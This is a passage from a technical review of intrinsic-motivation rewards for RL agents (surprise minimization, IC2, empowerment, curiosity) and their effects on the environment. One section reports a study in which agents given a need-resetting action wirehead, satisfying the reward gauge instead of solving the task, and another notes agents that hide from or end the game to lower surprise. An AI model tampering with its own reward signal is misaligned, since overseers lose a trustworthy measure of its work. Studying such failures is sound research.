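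These objections are serious for a theory meant to cover all human behaviour. They matter less to an engineer, who can write in the preferences an agent needs. But those preferences then account for much of the agent's behaviour, so the behaviour is weaker evidence about what minimizing surprise does by itself.

Friston's reply doesn't work for SMiRL as it stands, because an agent that stays in the dark comes to expect darkness. As with the lamp held on, 100 dark steps carry only 6.7 bits of surprise in total, compared with 664 bits for the animal with the fixed 1% expectation. Putting examples into the record beforehand, as Berseth and colleagues did in their imitation experiments, only slows the change. If the record starts with 99 light states and one dark one, the first dark step carries 6.64 bits, the hundredth about 1 bit and the thousandth 0.14. To keep an agent out of dark rooms for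 good, its expectation of light has to persist however much darkness it observes.

Theoretical work makes the same distinction. According to *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, an agent minimizes free energy by forming an accurate picture of its surroundings, but it steers towards particular conditions only if it has prior preferences.

### Keeping track of what is out of sight

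A designer can also leave out preferences and change what the surprise is about. *Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang, Berseth and colleagues, 2021) introduces IC2, short for intrinsic control via information capture, which rewards an agent according to its beliefs about the environment, including the parts outside its view. A belief here is a probability distribution over possible states of the world.

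In one example, an agent is outdoors near a goat, and its behavior depends on which entropy it minimizes. An agent that minimizes the entropy of its next observation will look for a spot where little happens. One that minimizes the entropy of its belief will find the goat and keep track of it, but has no reason to stop it from walking about as long as the walk is predictable. An agent that minimizes the entropy of all the states it believes the world has passed through does better by finding the goat and building a fence around it.

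Part of the inspiration is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts gas molecules into one half of a container by opening and closing a door. To sort them, the demon must first find out where they are.

The change also closes a gap in the older theory. Friston and others had argued that keeping sensations orderly also keeps the hidden states of the world orderly. Rhinehart and colleagues point out that the proof assumes a smooth one-to-one correspondence between states and observations. That assumption fails when the agent sees only part of the world, because an agent facing a wall sees the same thing for many different positions of the goat.

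The agent gets its beliefs from a latent state-space model, a neural network that compresses the history of camera images and actions into a state z, which the designers do not define in advance. One part of the network predicts the next state from the present state and action, p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁). Another part corrects the prediction with the new image, which gives the belief qₜ(z). A decoder turns states back into images. Training maximizes

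Σ E[ log p(oₜ | zₜ) − KL(qₜ ‖ p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)) ]

where oₜ is the image at step t. The left-hand term is high when the decoder can rebuild the image from the state. The other term penalizes corrections, so the network learns to predict well enough to need few of them. When an object leaves the view, no image corrects the prediction any more, and the belief about the object's position spreads out at whatever rate the model has learned that such objects move.

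The algorithm averages the beliefs of the episode so far:

q̄(z) = (1/t) Σ qᵢ(z)

Belief entropy, H(qₜ), measures how unsure the agent is at time t. Latent visitation entropy, the entropy of q̄, also rises when the world keeps changing, even if the agent is sure at every moment.

### Four rewards and a particle

Rhinehart and colleagues built four rewards from these quantities:

- Niche creation: r = E_q[log q̄(z)]
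- Certainty: r = E_q[log qₜ(z)] = −H(qₜ)
- Infogain: r = E[KL(qₜ ‖ p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁))]
- IC2: r = E_q[log q̄(z) − log qₜ(z)] = −KL(qₜ ‖ q̄)

Niche creation is the SMiRL formula applied to beliefs. Certainty rewards the agent for knowing the present state, and infogain rewards it according to how much each image corrects the prediction. IC2 is niche creation plus the entropy of the current belief, and Rhinehart and colleagues describe this entropy term as a bonus that encourages exploration.

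A toy case shows how they differ. At every step, a particle jumps to one of four cells chosen at random. The agent can hide where it sees nothing, watch the particle, or stop it for good and walk away. With an ideal model, the long-run rewards per step, in bits, are as follows.

| Agent's behaviour | SMiRL on raw observations | Niche creation | Certainty | Infogain | IC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
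| Hides while the particle moves | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Watches the moving particle | −2 | −2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Stops the particle and leaves | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that minimizes surprise over raw observations has no reason to prefer stopping the particle to hiding from it. Under niche creation, hiding carries a penalty of 2 bits per step, because the agent's model still includes a particle that could be in any of four places. Watching carries the same penalty, because the particle keeps visiting all four. The agent can avoid the penalty only by stopping the particle, and the benefit lasts after the agent leaves, because the particle stays where the agent remembers it.

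An agent rewarded for certainty about a single particle does equally well by watching it or stopping it. If there are two particles and the agent can't see both at once, watching one leaves 2 bits of uncertainty about the other, while stopping both leaves none because the agent can remember where they are. The reward therefore favours intervention when the agent has a narrow view and a memory, even though observation would otherwise be enough.

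The last column shows a weakness in IC2, the paper's main method. IC2 compares the current belief with the average belief, so an agent that is always ignorant in the same way gets the maximum reward of zero. In theory, then, IC2 has the same dark-room problem as SMiRL. But the toy case leaves out the period in which beliefs are still changing. Outside the toy case, particles move gradually, so when an agent loses sight of one, its belief about where the particle is keeps spreading for some time, which lowers its reward. The models in the experiments are also approximate. These differences may explain why IC2 agents did not settle into steady ignorance, but the formula alone doesn't rule it out.

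### A second policy to find the particles

An agent can reduce its uncertainty about a particle only if its model represents particles. If the agent never entered the busy part of the world early in training, its model would represent no particles there, so the agent would have no uncertainty to reduce and staying put would seem ideal.

Rhinehart and colleagues therefore trained a separate exploration policy, whose only job was to collect data for the model. Its reward is the amount of disagreement among seven versions of the prediction network:

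r_explore = Var[ log pᵢ(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) ]

The variance is over the seven versions i. They disagree most where the model has had too little data, so the exploration policy goes there. In every round of training, the exploration policy and the control policy each played 20 episodes. The latent model learned from all of them, but the control policy learned only from its own. Curiosity thus helped teach the model what the world contains, but the control policy never received this exploration reward.

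The arrangement resembles the exploration bonus that SMiRL needed in Haunted House, but IC2 explores in separate episodes, so exploration can't compete directly with the control reward. The agent still needs to explore, and minimizing surprise doesn't make it do so.

### Particles, monsters and a bouncing box

The team tested the rewards in three environments where the agent sees only part of the scene through a camera image.

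TwoRoom has one empty room and one with moving particles, which the agent can permanently stop by tagging them. The small version is a 5-by-5 world with two particles, and the agent sees a 3-by-3 patch of it. The large version is a 15-by-15 world with five particles, and the agent sees a 5-by-5 patch. In DefendTheCenter, a VizDoom scenario, the agent stands in the middle of a circular arena and can only turn or shoot while monsters approach. OneRoomCapture3D is a large room with a bouncing box, which the agent can freeze from nearby or pin against a wall.

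For each method, the team trained agents with three random seeds for 5 million steps and then ran 50 test episodes per seed. They recorded how many objects the agents stopped or killed, how many were in view and, in the particle and box worlds, the entropy of the objects' true positions. This last measure shows whether the agent made the world itself more orderly or only became more certain about it.

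IC2 and a variant that adds niche creation and infogain together gave the most control overall. Without any task reward, their agents found and stopped the moving objects and shot the monsters. In several environments they came close to reference policies that had privileged information. Infogain agents kept the objects in view but did not interfere with them. SMiRL agents, which were rewarded on raw observations, tended to hide, with few objects in view and few under their control. In TwoRoom they often went to the empty room while the particles kept moving in the other.

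A reward for information does lead an agent out of the dark room, as Seth and colleagues argue in their reply, but the infogain agents did no more than look. The experiment tests only part of Seth and colleagues' proposal, because expected free energy includes preferences as well as information gain.

In DefendTheCenter, the rewards produced different behavior. Infogain agents turned until a monster was close and then swung the camera back and forth across it, since its random movements kept providing information. Niche creation agents shot the monsters they saw at the start and then alternated between turning left and right. The game has no action for standing still, so alternating kept their view on an area they had just cleared. IC2 agents usually kept turning in one direction and shot monsters as they came into view.

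The niche creation agents controlled part of the arena and then avoided looking at the rest, even though their reward covered beliefs about things out of sight. Rhinehart and colleagues think the belief entropy bonus made the IC2 agents search for more monsters. In the toy case, niche creation is the better reward because it alone penalizes both hiding and watching. In training, the bonus apparently mattered more than a reward with the right optimum, since an agent that never looks for the remaining monsters gets no practice at removing them.

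In OneRoomCapture3D, IC2 agents usually walked up to the box and froze it. Agents rewarded for niche creation plus infogain tended to trap it against a wall without freezing it, so it bounced between the wall and the agent at every step. Rhinehart and colleagues suggest that this movement kept producing infogain, which was part of these agents' reward. The trapped box counted as captured, and this variant scored slightly higher on captures than IC2, but the box's position was more disorderly and the results varied more between runs.

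In plots of single episodes, the IC2 and niche creation rewards fell when an agent moved in to trap the box, then rose once the box was trapped. If the episode was long enough, the reward gained afterwards outweighed the reward lost during the preparations, as it does when the cartoon robot builds a shelter.

The experiments used three seeds, which is few, especially for methods whose results vary between runs, and the team built two of the environments for this study. Within those limits, the results show fairly clearly that trained agents can bring order to things they aren't looking at.

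### Satisfying the gauge instead of the need

An agent that looks away interferes mildly with its own reward, because it changes what reaches its sensor without changing the world. It could interfere more directly by altering the quantity used to calculate the reward, which researchers call wireheading.

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, studied it with a homeostatic reward. The reward is based on needs and has nothing to do with surprise, but it resembles the built-in expectations in Friston's reply to the dark room problem. The agent has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each starts at 0.5 and grows slowly towards a maximum of 1, and the matching event relieves it. The total drive is the sum of the squared needs, and the reward is the fall in drive at each step:

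D(h) = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²,  rₜ = D(hₜ) − D(hₜ₊₁)

Summing the reward over an episode cancels the intermediate values and leaves the starting drive minus the final drive. The starting drive is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, so no behaviour can earn more than 0.75 from this source. This cap also limits how much reward an agent can get by cheating, though that may not make the reward safe.

Metoyer then gave the agents an action that sets all three needs to zero. Using it at the start gives the agent the full reward of 0.75 at once, but using it again adds no net reward in the long run. If each need grows by 1/160 per step and nothing else relieves it, the drive rises to 0.012 in the ten steps after a reset. Another reset then gives a reward of 0.012, which offsets what the agent lost while the needs were growing.

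The task was DoorKey, a small grid world where the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Solving it earned a task reward on top of the homeostatic one. The agent learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the reset action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. In KeyCorridor, another key-and-door task, it learned the task in 20 of 20 runs without the reset and 0 of 20 with it.

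These agents earned less reward than they could have by solving the task. Metoyer calculated that on each of 200 sampled DoorKey layouts, an agent could reset its needs once or twice, solve the task and earn at least 1.46 in discounted reward. The trained agents earned about 0.7, which included almost all of the homeostatic reward and almost none of the task reward. Their actions also stayed close to random, so it would be misleading to say they had mastered the exploit. At the slower growth rate, they pressed the reset less often than a random policy would.

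Metoyer suggests, but did not test, that random behaviour already includes enough presses to keep the needs low, and that the resulting frequent small rewards outweigh the rare one for reaching the goal. The agents learned with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm that Rhinehart and colleagues also used. In the DoorKey setting that allowed a fair comparison, agents with no homeostatic reward solved the task in 11 of 20 runs, compared with 1 of 20 for agents with a reward they could tamper with.

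Penalizing the agent for pressing the reset restored its performance on the task. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, 3 of 20 runs solved DoorKey, and with 0.1 or more, all 20 did. Metoyer had predicted that only 3 runs would solve it at 0.1. The experiments cover two grid worlds and essentially one configuration of PPO, and the reset was available at every step. Metoyer did not test whether other intrinsic rewards are as open to tampering, so it is unknown whether a surprise minimizer would reset its own record or model in the same way.

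The reset action is a compact version of Sun and Firestone's Homeostatic Room. It meets every built-in need, so the agent has no reason left to do what those needs were meant to encourage. Preferences can get an agent out of a dark room, but they also add a measurement that the agent can tamper with.

### When does avoidance turn into intervention?

The most informative comparison is between SMiRL on raw observations and niche creation, because both use the same formula. SMiRL agents hid from moving objects, while niche creation agents in DefendTheCenter shot the monsters they first saw. This difference is probably due in large part to niche creation penalizing the agent for disorder it can't see. The latent model also served as the niche creation policy's memory, which may have helped it act.

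A built-in preference for light will make an agent leave a dark room, but it won't make the agent stop the particles moving, because the agent can satisfy the preference in a bright, empty room next door. To make it intervene, the designer would need to give it a preference about the particles themselves or a reward that covers whatever it knows about.

In IC2, that knowledge came from a separate policy with a different reward. The benefit of intervening also builds slowly. Suppose an agent with the niche creation reward spends ten steps finding and stopping the four-cell particle, and has no idea of its position until then. On the first step afterwards, its surprise is still 1.65 bits, compared with 2 bits for hiding, because the average belief includes those ten steps. By the ninetieth step after the particle stops, surprise has fallen to 0.11 bits. Much of that advantage would disappear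 in a short episode, or if the particle soon started moving again.

Finally, the agent needs a way to stop moving objects. TwoRoom and OneRoomCapture3D provide an action that stops an object permanently, so no agent had to work out how to build the goat's fence. The closest any came was pinning the box between itself and a wall.

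## What do empowerment-maximizing agents do to their environment?

Agents that maximize empowerment have assembled staircases, bridges and dams in a block world, and rough shelters in a survival game. Their reward has no term for building, so a structure increases the reward only if it gives the agent more outcomes to choose from. The agent's body and the variables its designers count toward empowerment strongly affect what it builds, clears away or leaves alone.

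### Counting reachable cells

In a grid world without randomness, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states an agent can reach in a given number of steps. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv calculated it in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005) for an agent that senses only its own position and can stay put or move to one of four neighbouring cells. On an infinite open grid, the agent can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps, so five steps give 61 cells, or 5.93 bits of empowerment.

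In a corner, two walls reduce the number of cells an agent can reach in n steps to (n + 1)(n + 2)/2. For five steps, that is 21 cells, or 4.39 bits of empowerment. A closed five-by-five room also shows how much the time horizon matters.

| Steps | Cells in reach from the centre | Empowerment at the centre (bits) | Cells in reach from a corner | Empowerment in the corner (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
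| 1 | 5 | 2.32 | 3 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 13 | 3.70 | 6 | 2.58 |
| 4 | 25 | 4.64 | 15 | 3.91 |
| 8 | 25 | 4.64 | 25 | 4.64 |

An agent that looks only a few steps ahead has a reason to leave the corner, because it can reach fewer positions from there. If it looks eight steps ahead, it can reach every position from anywhere, so it has no reason to move.

Klyubin and colleagues then put a box on the open floor. A box that can't be moved blocks paths, which lowers five-step empowerment nearby to as little as 5.86 bits, or 58 reachable cells. A box that the agent can both push and sense raises empowerment to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can bring about some 220 combinations of its own position and the box's. If the agent can push the box but not sense it, the box has no effect on empowerment. An agent that maximizes empowerment is therefore drawn toward a box it can push and sense, and away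 from one it can't move.

Klyubin and colleagues later used a greedy rule to turn the measure into behaviour. The program calculates the empowerment of the state that would follow each available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest value, without planning any further.

### Three bodies in a block world

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) applies the greedy rule in a three-dimensional world inspired by Minecraft. The agent has twelve possible actions. It can walk in four directions, pick up or put down a block in any of six neighbouring positions, destroy the block it is carrying (it can carry only one), or do nothing. Earth blocks stay in place even with nothing beneath them.

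The horizon was 15 steps, which allows 12¹⁵, or about 15 quadrillion, action sequences. The program instead tried 1,000 random sequences from each candidate state and counted the different positions in which the agent ended up. If a fraction p of all sequences lead to some position, the chance of finding it in m samples is

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

With 1,000 sampled sequences, there is a 63% chance of finding a position that one sequence in 1,000 reaches, and less than a 10% chance of finding one that only one in 10,000 reaches. The estimate is therefore usually too low, and it favours places that the agent could reach in many ways. Salge and colleagues regard this preference as a useful accident, since the agent is less likely to lose access to such places when something blocks a path.

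Three agents with the same controller but different bodies started in identical worlds, three blocks wide, three deep and eight high, with earth in the lowest five layers. After 1,000 turns, an observer could have told from the blocks alone how each agent moved. The climbing agent, which could step up one block at a time, usually dug down and used the earth to build staircases. The flying agent, for which earth was only an obstacle, dug out blocks and destroyed them, reliably clearing the central column. The third agent, which could neither climb nor fly, mostly left the ground as it was because it could never have got out of a hole.

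That last agent's empowerment included all the places it could have reached by digging, even though it never went to them and could not have returned. Salge and colleagues mention a proposed variant, sustainable empowerment, that counts only states from which the agent could come back.

An agent can gain empowerment by moving to a better place or by improving the place it is in. Salge and colleagues suggest telling these apart by replacing the agent with another in the same world. A newcomer with a similar body could use the staircase, but it would gain nothing from an earlier agent's walk to the middle of a maze. They also computed the empowerment that each of the other bodies would have had in the agent's position. The climber and the flyer each made a world that suited its own body better than the other's, and for most of the climber's run, the other bodies would have had less empowerment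 than it did.

All these structures help the agent move around, because the program distinguished outcomes only by the agent's position. If it had also counted the positions of blocks, blocks would have been a source of options, like the pushable box, and the flying agent would have lost some options each time it destroyed one. Whether an empowerment maximizer removes a resource or keeps it can depend on a single variable that the designer includes or leaves out.

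### Bridges, islands and dams

Salge and colleagues then added lava. An agent next to lava dies, and its movement commands no longer have any effect. It can reach only one position, so its empowerment, the logarithm of the number of reachable positions, is zero. The agent therefore needs no separate penalty for dying, but the world model has to specify that death has this effect.

In one experiment, a stream of lava cut the agents off from most of their world. Nearly all of them immediately started building a bridge, taking a block from one step back and placing it over the middle of the stream, and then crossed. At each step, an agent chose the action that most increased its options, although the whole sequence looks like a plan to reach the other side. Carrying a block increased its options, and so did putting the block down in the right place.

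In another experiment the lava started above ground in one corner and spread every fifth turn. The agents barely responded to it until it began to cut off many of their sampled paths. In about 50 trials no agent died. Most often, they put down a block and stood on it while lava covered the ground, sometimes on a single block with nothing left to do. The next most common response was to dig down, close the hole overhead and excavate tunnels. Some agents used blocks and holes from their earlier digging to complete a dam and trench, which stopped the flow. All the runs began in the same state, so these differences came from random sampling.

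No agent died in the fifty trials, but the agents had an exact model of a deterministic world. They could simulate the lava before it arrived and never had to learn that it kills. The experiment shows what the objective favours once an agent knows how its world works, but it does not show whether an agent could learn such behaviour from experience.

### Fixed sequences and reactive skills

The block-world program evaluated action sequences fixed in advance, which researchers call open-loop behaviour. Closed-loop behaviour responds to what happens along the way. Suppose there are two buttons and two doors, a coin toss just before each press decides which button opens which door, and a light shows the result. An agent that must choose a button before seeing the light cannot influence which door opens, so its empowerment is zero. An agent that sees the light first has 1 bit of empowerment, because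 it can choose which door opens.

In their introduction to empowerment, Salge and colleagues guessed that the difference would be small in most scenarios. That seems right for fully predictable worlds like theirs. But in a game with roaming enemies, a list of several hundred actions chosen in advance would be of little use.

Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Jimenez Rezende produced the first deep-learning version in 2015, still with fixed sequences. As Ji and colleagues describe the method, a neural network called a decoder looks at the starting state and the final state and tries to infer which actions came in between. The better it does, the more information the actions must have left in the world:

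I(actions; final state) ≥ H(actions) + E[ log q(actions | start, final state) ]

Here q is the probability that the decoder gives to the actions the agent took. If the agent picks among four sequences with equal probability, H is 2 bits. If the decoder always gives the true sequence a probability of 1, all 2 bits got through. If it always gives the true sequence a probability of one half, at least 1 bit did. The program can learn this from experience, without enumerating every sequence.

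Mohamed and Rezende's method was hard to train. When Ji and colleagues tried it on a ball in a walled box, it failed to identify the centre as the most empowered position. They had to write their own version because no code had been published, and that version may have caused some of the trouble.

### One policy to measure options and another to seek them

Ji and colleagues' own algorithm in *Scaling Empowered Agents* is SEE, short for "skills estimate empowerment". It trains two policies side by side.

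One policy learns skills. It receives an extra input z, which the program draws at random when a skill begins and then holds fixed, so that different values of z can produce different behaviour. A classifier looks at the state s₀ where the skill began and a later state s₊, and estimates which z was in use. The skill policy earns

r = log [ q(z | s₀, s₊) / p(z) ]

where p(z) is the probability of that skill before anyone has seen the outcome. With eight equally likely skills, a classifier that is certain and correct gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and one that can only guess gives zero. SEE draws z from a continuous range, but the principle is the same. These skills are closed-loop, since the policy sees the current state at every step.

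The average of this reward links the two kinds of empowerment, effective (what a given set of behaviours transmits) and potential (the most that any set could transmit):

average skill reward ≤ effective empowerment ≤ potential empowerment

The other policy does not take z as an input. Its reward in each state is the expected skill reward from there, averaged over eight random skills, so it learns to go where the skills have the most distinguishable results. In each training episode, this policy acts for 100 steps, and then a random skill takes over from wherever the agent is. This handover trains the skills in the places the agent is likely to seek out. When Ji and colleagues trained the two policies separately, the agents no longer reliably reached those places.

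### An ant, a ball and three cubes

Three of the four main tests use simulated physics. In Ant, a legged robot shares a walled arena with a ball, and Ji and colleagues counted all 42 variables of the scene, including joint angles. The robot walked to the middle of the arena and stayed there, as expected from the counts for the five-by-five room. Its skills then moved it in different directions.

AntSoccer uses the same robot and arena, but empowerment is measured only over the ball's two coordinates. The robot went to the ball and used its skills to kick and dribble it in different directions. In BuilderBench, where empowerment is measured over the positions of three cubes in a corner, a gripper moved behind the cubes and waited, and it used its skills to knock them around.

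The older methods did worse. Mohamed and Rezende's method barely moved the robot in either arena. With LatentGCE, a method from 2021, the robot sometimes reached the ball but then kicked it into a far corner, where the robot has less influence over it.

The empowerment-seeking policy mostly took up a good position in these three tasks and did little to improve the environment, as judged by the test of putting in another agent. The skills changed the environment, but they scattered the cubes instead of arranging them, because their reward depends only on whether different skills have different results.

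### Tools and houses in Craftax

The fourth test is closer to the claims people make for empowerment. Ji and colleagues used Craftax-Classic, a fast version of Crafter, which is a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The player gathers materials, makes tools, eats, drinks, sleeps and fights off zombies and skeletons. The agent sees only part of the world, encoded as 1,345 numbers, and has 17 actions. The researchers used a list of 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe, to evaluate the agents but not to train them.

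After a billion steps, the agents unlocked 7 to 8 achievements per episode, averaged over five training runs. The best earlier result for an intrinsic exploration method was about 5.5. In one recorded episode, the empowerment-seeking policy gathered wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword within its 100 steps. From there, different skills led the agent to make a pickaxe, plant a sapling, collect stone, build a furnace, sleep or defeat an enemy.

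The agents also dodged and killed zombies and skeletons. Early in training they learned to build what Ji and colleagues call a house, made of plants and crafting tables, when enemies came at night. A comparison agent that received a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive learned to survive but never did the more complex crafting.

### How much of this comes from counting the inventory?

Ji and colleagues defined empowerment in this game over the 12 inventory features they gave the classifier. They left out health, hunger and thirst because an agent with full control over its health would also need a skill for damaging it. The choice is sensible, but it makes some of the results less surprising, because rewarding an agent for having more possible inventories comes close to rewarding it for gathering materials. An agent with wood beside a crafting table can keep the wood, make a sword or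 make a pickaxe, so it can reach three inventories (1.58 bits), while an agent with no materials and none nearby can reach only the inventory it has.

Fighting and sheltering are better evidence, since enemies are not part of the inventory. The agents learned to survive them as a means of continuing to change what they carry. The reward also favours survival, because true empowerment is never negative and an agent therefore gains nothing by ending an episode early. A surprise minimizer's reward can be negative at every step, which is why some of Berseth and colleagues' agents learned to end the game.

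The houses are harder to interpret. Placing a plant or a crafting table uses up materials, which changes the inventory, so a skill might place tiles only to change the inventory. But the link with nightfall and enemies suggests that the houses serve as shelter. Removing the enemies and checking whether the agents still build would settle the question, but the paper reports no such test. Each illustrated behaviour comes from a single training run. Stills from the other four runs also show placed tiles, but the paper doesn't report how often the agents build or whether they live longer when they do.

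Much of the achievement score may reflect a drive to produce varied outcomes rather than a search for empowered states. For the first 600 million steps, Ji and colleagues left out the part of the skill reward that makes it a valid estimate of empowerment, because that part discourages exploration. They then phased it in, and the change was 40% complete at a billion steps. Agents that never received this part unlocked more than nine achievements, although their estimates did not measure empowerment. Agents that received it from the start unlocked far fewer. Another variant scored well on achievements while its empowerment estimate collapsed.

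The comparison with earlier methods is also not quite even. To train the classifier, the program copied game states and ran extra skills from the copies, which added 0.9 simulator steps for every step in the official count. This training also requires an environment whose states the program can copy.

### When a high score means very little

An agent can have high empowerment over things that don't matter. Suppose a robot can place its foot in any of 1,024 positions, each only slightly apart from the next, and a classifier can distinguish them all. The robot then has 10 bits of empowerment without leaving its spot. If positions vary continuously and nothing limits precision, its empowerment has no upper bound.

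Ji and colleagues dealt with this by adding noise to the states the classifier sees during training, so that only larger differences count. They also kept the classifier simple. When they tried a more flexible one, the empowerment estimate in Ant went up while the behaviour got worse. In AntSoccer, the flexible version's skills barely moved the ball. Over training, the ball visited 280 of the arena's 576 squares, compared with 539 for the standard version.

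Even in the standard version, Ji and colleagues used different classifiers for the two kinds of environment, because the one that worked best in Craftax led the Ant agent to exploit tiny movements. For this reason they judged their agents by outside measures, such as distance to the ball, as well as by the empowerment estimate. Choosing those measures requires deciding beforehand what counts as worthwhile control.

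### Which states are empowering?

Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, approach the subject through proofs and small grid worlds. Each policy that an agent could follow from a state s leads to a certain distribution over future states. Call the set of all these distributions P(s). Potential empowerment turns out to be the radius of this set:

E(s) = min_q max_{p in P(s)} KL(p‖q)

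Here q is the distribution that is the best centre for the set, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in the bound on surprise. The radius is large when the agent can bring about futures that differ greatly from one another.

A state can be central in this sense without being in the middle of the map. In one grid world, the agent starts in a hallway with a key at the far end that opens otherwise closed areas. An empowerment-maximizing agent fetched the key before going to the middle of the room. This is a clearer example of acquiring a tool than Craftax, because an exact calculation shows that holding the key widens the range of futures the agent can reach.

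Empowerment can also peak in doorways. *The Geometry of Empowerment* proves that, in worlds with separate states, potential empowerment measures how much faster an agent reaches future states by committing to one skill than by picking skills at random. If a random skill reaches some state on one try in eight and the right skill reaches it every time, commitment cuts the expected number of tries from eight to one, a gain of 3 bits. The choice of skill matters a great deal in a doorway. In the test grids, empowerment with a long horizon peaked at the door wherever the researchers put it. With a short horizon, it sometimes peaked in the middle of each room instead.

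Salge and colleagues had proposed that maximizing empowerment would prepare an agent for many different goals, but warned that such an agent will not seek out a goal state that offers few options. The new theory supports part of the proposal. If each state is given an independent random reward after the agent has learned its skills, with no state favoured beforehand, and the agent picks its best skill, its expected reward is at least about half the information its skills transmit, in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

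This is a guaranteed minimum, and the state with more empowerment is not always the better place to wait. Suppose that from state A an agent can reach either of two outcomes without fail. From state B it can aim at any of three outcomes, but it reaches its target only 80% of the time and otherwise lands on one of the other two at random. Empowerment is 1 bit at A and 0.66 bits at B, so an empowerment maximizer prefers A. But if the outcomes get independent random rewards with mean zero and standard deviation 1, the best choice yields an average reward of 0.56 at A and 0.59 at B, because the third option more than makes up for the lower reliability.

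The guarantee fails altogether in two other cases. In continuous worlds with smoothly varying rewards, skills can be perfectly distinguishable and still earn nearly the same reward, as with the robot's 1,024 footholds. And if rewards depend mainly on things the agent controls poorly, it may gain empowerment over something irrelevant. The second failure is probably more common, because most real tasks favour some states over others.

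### Stable or only responsive?

The evidence suggests that these agents stabilize the world only where disorder threatens their options. Of the three responses to spreading lava, only the dam stopped it, and the most common response was to stand on an island while lava covered everything else. The flying agent demolished the ground, and the skills in BuilderBench sent the cubes in all directions. Even the agent that refused to dig was protecting its own options rather than the ground, since the flying agent, which lost no options by destroying blocks, destroyed them permanently.

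An empowerment maximizer should also remove noise that weakens its influence, as with the faulty lamp. The block world could not test this because it contains no chance, and Salge and colleagues explain that their sampling method would not work if it did. Craftax does contain chance, and killing zombies would make the results of an agent's actions more predictable. But it also keeps the agent alive, so it would not clearly show that the agent was removing noise. Ji and colleagues also did not measure how disorderly the world became, whereas Rhinehart and colleagues did so by tracking the true positions of particles and boxes.

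If an agent can permanently freeze a moving box, as in Rhinehart and colleagues' experiments, stabilizing the environment and keeping options open would call for different actions, as they do when an agent can jam the lamp's switch. An empowerment maximizer that can push the box would lose that influence by freezing it, so it should leave the box unfrozen unless the box's own motion removes more options than pushing it provides.

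Once an empowerment maximizer has found a spot with high empowerment, it may have little left to do. The robot stayed in the middle of the arena, and the gripper stayed behind the cubes. Salge and colleagues point out that such an agent will settle for high empowerment even if it knows little about the rest of its world. A region it has not explored may also look noisy in its model, so it will tend to stay away, even though exploring the region might reveal more options than it has anywhere else.

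## What do curiosity-driven agents do to their environment?

Curiosity rewards an agent for going to places that its model cannot predict, which an empowerment maximizer tends to avoid. Curious agents have unlocked doors, kept a ball in play and jumped over the wall of a maze, apparently because each action led to something they could not yet predict. Similar agents have stepped back and forth across a doorway, or stayed near walls that moved at random. Much of the difference between these behaviors comes from how the reward formula treats randomness.

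### Four ways to measure unfamiliarity

The simplest curiosity reward is a bonus based on n(s), the number of times the agent has visited state s. For example, a bonus of 1/√n(s) is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. Counting works in a small grid, but an agent that sees a game through its screen hardly ever sees exactly the same picture twice, so nearly every count would stay at one.

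Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, get a similar signal without counting. Their method, RND, uses two neural networks. A target network with random, frozen weights turns each picture x into a list of numbers f(x). A predictor network learns to reproduce those numbers from the pictures the agent has met, and the reward is its error:

r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

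The numbers are arbitrary, but networks make smaller errors on pictures like those they have trained on, so a large error indicates that a picture is unfamiliar.

The intrinsic curiosity module, ICM, rewards errors about what happens next. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, wanted to avoid an agent that watches leaves in a breeze forever because it cannot predict each leaf. They therefore train a network to look at two successive frames and guess which action the agent took in between. The features φ that help with this guess become the agent's description of the world. Another network predicts the next features from the present ones and the action, and the reward is proportional to its error:

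r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

where η sets the scale. Leaves reveal nothing about the agent's action, so the features have no need to represent them. The same is true of an oncoming car with another driver, though, and Pathak and colleagues did want to keep things that can affect the agent. In their large-scale study of curiosity, Burda and colleagues accordingly list it as a possible weakness that these features omit important things the agent cannot immediately influence.

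Ensemble disagreement, the reward behind Rhinehart and colleagues' exploration policy, uses several predictors at once. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, train five networks from different starting weights, each on its own random sample of the agent's experience. The reward is the variance of their predictions:

r = average over i of ‖fᵢ(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²

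Here f̄ is the mean prediction. The formula does not depend on what actually happens next. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) applies the idea to an agent with a learned world model and argues that the predictions should become identical once the agent has explored everything.

### Why prediction error keeps rewarding noise

Take the lamp with the loose contact again, and let x be 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. If a model guesses m and the lamp's long-run average is μ, the expected squared error has two parts:

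E[(x − m)²] = Var(x) + (μ − m)²

Var(x) comes from the lamp's randomness and equals 0.25 for a lamp that is on half the time. (μ − m)² comes from the model's error in estimating the mean. If the model predicts the average of the n flickers observed so far, this term averages 0.25/n, so it shrinks as n grows. A prediction-error reward is the sum of the two terms, so its average never falls below 0.25.

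Disagreement between models excludes the lamp's randomness. Models trained on different flickers make different predictions at first, but all the predictions approach one half with more training, so their variance approaches zero. Learning progress, the fall in error after an update, also excludes the 0.25, because that error is present both before and after the update. The table gives expected values, assuming many models, each trained on its own n flickers.

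| Flickers watched (n) | Squared prediction error | Disagreement | Learning progress from one more flicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.275 | 0.025 | 0.0023 |
| 100 | 0.2525 | 0.0025 | 0.000025 |
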